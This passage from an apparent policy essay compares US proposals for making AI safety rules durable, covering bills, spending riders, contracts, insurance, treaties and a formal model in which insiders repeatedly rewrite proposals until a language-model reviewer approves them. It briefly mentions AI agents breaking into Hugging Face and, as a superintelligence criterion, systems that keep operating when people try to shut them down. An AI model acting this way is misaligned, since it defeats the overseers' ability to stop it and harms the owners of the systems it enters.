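| CLAIM Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Developers are liable for certain harms their systems cause | Discussion draft |
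| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, Democrat | Developers pause advanced work until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Independent technical agency | Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat | Developers answer to a regulator with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration | Campaign proposal |

If Congress passed any of these proposals, a later government would need new legislation to repeal it. They differ more in how easily a hostile government could weaken them without repeal.

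**Codifying the institute.** The commerce secretary can still rename, redirect or close the US institute, because the bills to establish it in law expired in January 2025. Warner's SAFE AI Act comes closest to preventing this, but it would protect the testing rather than the institute. Under the act, a secretary who disliked the tests could not abolish them but could assign them to only a few people.

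A statute that only named the institute would protect even less. It would have allowed almost everything Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did in June 2025, when he gave the institute new tasks and left loss of control off its list of risks. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to list the dangers the institute must test for and require it to report the results. The institute would still need Congress to fund it each year.

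**Attaching provisions to larger bills.** Two statutes limited how much of Biden's AI policy the new administration could discard, and Congress had passed both as part of much larger bills. The AI in Government Act was in the spending package of December 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act was in the defence bill of December 2022. The earlier act required the budget office to replace Biden's memorandum when cancelling it, and the later one helped preserve the public inventories of government AI.

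A president who objects to one clause in the annual defence bill has to veto the whole bill. Trump did this in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. This makes the bill a promising route for AI safety policy, and its provisions can become permanent law.

A condition in a spending bill is weaker, because it normally lapses when that year's funding ends. But Congress often copies such conditions from one year to the next. Sixty-six years after President Roosevelt provided for a Legal Examining Unit, Congress was still banning funding for it this way. Opponents of regulation can also use spending bills, and Trump's allies have already tried to add limits on state AI laws to them.

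Obernolte's **FRONTIER Act** would require developers to adopt a risk-based framework for building and releasing their most advanced models, in addition to the audits and reports. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The companies' duties would continue under any secretary, although one who disliked the law could neglect to enforce them. The emergency power would have an effect only if the secretary chose to use it. Lieu's bill has the same weakness, since it would let the homeland security secretary decide whether to order a shutdown.

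National Law Review counts both bills among the bipartisan proposals that the 60-vote rule favours. Bipartisan support could also help a law survive later, since some of its backers would probably be in the next majority. But eleven co-sponsors is a small start in a chamber of 435.

**Cantwell's framework.** Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which has led the chamber's work on AI. Her definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control over autonomous agents, the failure of critical safeguards and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable successors. It would cover some dangers that California's SB 53 covers only after someone has died or been injured. But NIST would write the standards, and the president controls NIST, so a later administration could relax them without repealing the law.

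**Lawsuits by injured parties.** Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer in federal court when its system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. A separate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents. These bills address the problem the TikTok statute exposed, because a president can tell the attorney general not to enforce a law but cannot order private plaintiffs to drop their cases. But they offer little protection against a first catastrophe, since courts award damages only after the harm.

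**A new agency.** The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. The pause would therefore stay in place if Congress could not agree, whereas under most other proposals a deadlock leaves developers free to continue.

El-Sayed also wants an independent agency. But after the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, a president could almost certainly dismiss the leaders of any agency with such enforcement powers. Agencies in Lewis's study ended at a high rate, which is another reason not to rely on an agency alone.

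None of these proposals is close to becoming law. According to National Law Review, many may fail before the 2028 election because of vetoes, the 60-vote rule and disagreement among Democrats, whose ideas range from NIST standards to a federal charter for AI companies modelled on bank charters. Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk.

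Public opinion is more favourable to new rules. An October survey cited by National Law Review found that 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with their effect on electricity prices. It may therefore be easiest to build a majority for cheaper electricity, which would not make AI models safer.

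### Devices that need no safety statute

A government can also try to protect a policy through money, contracts or promises to other countries. The evidence for these methods comes from individual cases, so it is of little help in judging how often they work.

**Multi-year funding.** In 2023, British ministers conditionally promised to fund their testing institute until the end of the decade, and the institute has since grown under two new prime ministers. But both wanted to keep it, so the promise has not yet stopped a government from abandoning it.

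The US Congress can fund a program for several years at once, but it can also cancel that funding later. It used to fund public broadcasting two years in advance, partly to protect broadcasters from political pressure. In July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion of that funding in a bill that needed only simple majorities and the president's signature. Money an agency has already spent on staff, computers and published research is safer, because a later Congress cannot recover most of it.

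**Contracts.** A NIST guideline is voluntary, but if two companies write it into a contract, each can hold the other to it even after a president withdraws the guideline. National Law Review advises companies to follow NIST's frameworks and to review the promises about AI in their agreements with model suppliers. However, the parties can renegotiate such contracts or let them expire.

Government contracts protect safety policy less, because control of the government can change with an election. Federal agencies usually reserve the right to end a contract for convenience, which means they can end it even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that contracts offer weak protection, since the company's limits on military use led the government to label it a supply chain risk.

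**Insurance.** An insurer can demand safety tests before it covers a developer, whoever is president. The best precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers helped establish in 1894 to test electrical products for fire risk, and which still certifies products. But this is one success, and electrical fires were frequent enough for insurers to learn from their losses. A catastrophe involving a frontier model might have no precedent and cost more than any insurer could pay. Insurers also care mainly about losses for which their customers are liable, so insurance would work better alongside a law like the CLAIM Act than in place of one.

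**Agreements between countries.** The international network of testing institutes kept all ten members after Trump took office, although it dropped "safety" from its name. So an agreement can survive a change of government, but the network requires little of its members. The 2015 Paris climate agreement is a harder test. The United States left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026, while almost every other country stayed.

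Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed compact on AI might similarly survive an American withdrawal, but it would lose much of its value because most leading developers are American and other countries can test only the models they can access.

### The case against making policy hard to change

These devices protect bad policies as well as good ones. A rule that seems sensible in 2026 may stop working well, partly because nobody knows which measurements will indicate danger in later models. Biden's order, both California bills and the South Korean law used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. That figure could become far too low if ordinary models grow past it, or too high if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

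The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard it is to define future technology. Its criteria for superintelligence include being able to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the bill appeared. Unless the final text required a system to meet several criteria together, a ban on future superintelligence could apply to products already on sale.

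Early mistakes can also persist. Freitas-Groff finds that narrow referendum wins last for decades, which may encourage supporters of safety measures but also means that a few uninformed votes can decide policy for a generation. Colorado's legislature was able to replace its AI law before it took effect because nothing made the law unusually hard to change.

Critics also argue that entrenchment is undemocratic. Voters knew in 2024 that Trump intended to cancel Biden's order, and those who supported him for that reason were entitled to see him do it. Two years later, a majority chose legislators who want stronger rules. Entrenching the existing policy before either election would have favoured earlier voters over those who wanted to change it.

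The next entrenched policy may also be one that AI safety advocates oppose. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. If the Senate had agreed, the moratorium would have become law, and the new Democratic majorities could not have repealed it over Trump's veto.

### When a successor learns to use the safeguards

Peterson (2026) makes a different objection in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, which is about governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. A language model's output is uncertain, so an agency that relies on one needs fixed criteria, records and review procedures to defend its decisions. Those routines help overseers detect violations, but officials also learn from them what will pass review. A later government can use that knowledge to abuse its power without visibly breaking a rule.

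Peterson imagines a president who wants to use a regulator against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the president would have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If the agency relies on a language model to review decisions, loyal staff can keep rewriting a proposal until the model accepts it, then reuse the successful version elsewhere.

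The formal model has three stages. A state first sets up safeguards, such as access controls and a right of appeal. Its agencies then adopt AI under pressure to work faster and more cheaply. Finally, a new executive, either democratic or autocratic, takes over. Every proposed action either passes review or is flagged, and Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface". The term refers to compliance with administrative rules, not to whether an AI system shares human goals.

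An autocrat can break the rules openly, which succeeds with probability F<sub>0</sub>, or look for harmful actions that pass review. The chance that the search succeeds is 1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>, where μ = μ<sub>0</sub> + ηxs. The share of government work that goes through the review process is x, and s is how far the agency has standardised its criteria. The term η measures how easily insiders can exploit the process, given the safeguards, and μ<sub>0</sub> is the risk without the review process. Democratic control fails if either method works, so the total risk is F = 1 − (1 − F<sub>0</sub>)e<sup>−μ</sup>.

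Standardising the criteria makes open violations easier to detect, which lowers F<sub>0</sub>, but it also raises μ. The reduction in F<sub>0</sub> shrinks as procedures improve, because the most blatant abuses are already hard to hide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that μ<sub>0</sub> is zero and ηx is 0.4, and that F<sub>0</sub> is 60 percent with no standardisation, 20 percent when s is one half and 15 percent when s is one. The total risk then falls from 60 percent with no standardisation to about 35 percent when s is one half, but rises to 43 percent when s is one. If the agency used the process for only a quarter as much work, the total risk would be about 24 percent when s is one half and 23 percent when s is one, so further standardisation would still help slightly.

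Peterson also explains why agencies may go past the safest point. As they send more cases through the system, they have too few staff to check the doubtful ones by hand and must standardise further. After a budget crisis has pushed them to expand, a later democratic government may find a full redesign too expensive and repair only part of the system.

The model describes how codification could be dangerous, but it contains no data on how often this happens. Its central result depends on codification leaving enough legally doubtful actions to exploit. In a variant where clearer rules remove those grey areas fast enough, the danger from further codification disappears. The result also concerns an autocratic successor, which is a much narrower case than an ordinary change of government.

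It applies most directly to rules such as the budget office's memoranda on government AI, and less directly to laws for private developers. But powers over companies can also pass to people lawmakers did not have in mind. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and eight years later Lutnick used it to make Anthropic withdraw two models while the company was suing the administration. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary could do something similar by declaring an imminent catastrophic risk. A requirement to publish the evidence and defend it quickly in court would make a false declaration harder to sustain.

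### How to protect a policy and still correct it

Peterson does not oppose records or standard procedures, but recommends separating what helps overseers from what helps insiders. A government could keep full records but limit how many versions of a decision officials may submit for review. It could also place the reviewers outside the office that carries out the decision, and let courts reverse harmful actions quickly. These measures all depend on staff and authority that a determined successor might cut.

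The reply to the democratic objection is that voters' representatives can still repeal a statute, but they have to debate the repeal and vote on it in public, whereas a president can cancel an executive order before most people have heard of it. Delaying a repeal can also protect later voters' choices if it prevents a disaster that no election could undo. That argument supports testing and emergency powers better than it supports safety rules in general. The reply also has a weakness in the United States, where 41 senators can stop a clear majority from fixing a mistake.

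If a law expires after a set period, its supporters have to show that it still works, but its opponents can end it just by preventing a vote. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. For AI safety, a compulsory review without automatic expiry would be less risky. California's SB 53 stays in force but requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027.

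Legislators can also put the main duty in the statute and delegate the technical details. Congress might require independent tests before release and leave NIST to decide which models need them and how to run them. Cantwell's framework works roughly like this, as does the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would have NIST write and maintain security standards for AI agents. Technical staff can revise such standards much faster than Congress can amend a law.

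Delegation gives a hostile government the same flexibility. South Korea's government can raise its computing threshold by decree, and an American administration could set NIST's threshold so high that it covered no models. Congress could prevent this by letting NIST tighten a standard on its own but requiring a vote of Congress to loosen it. But if NIST then made a standard too strict, correcting the error would take an act of Congress.
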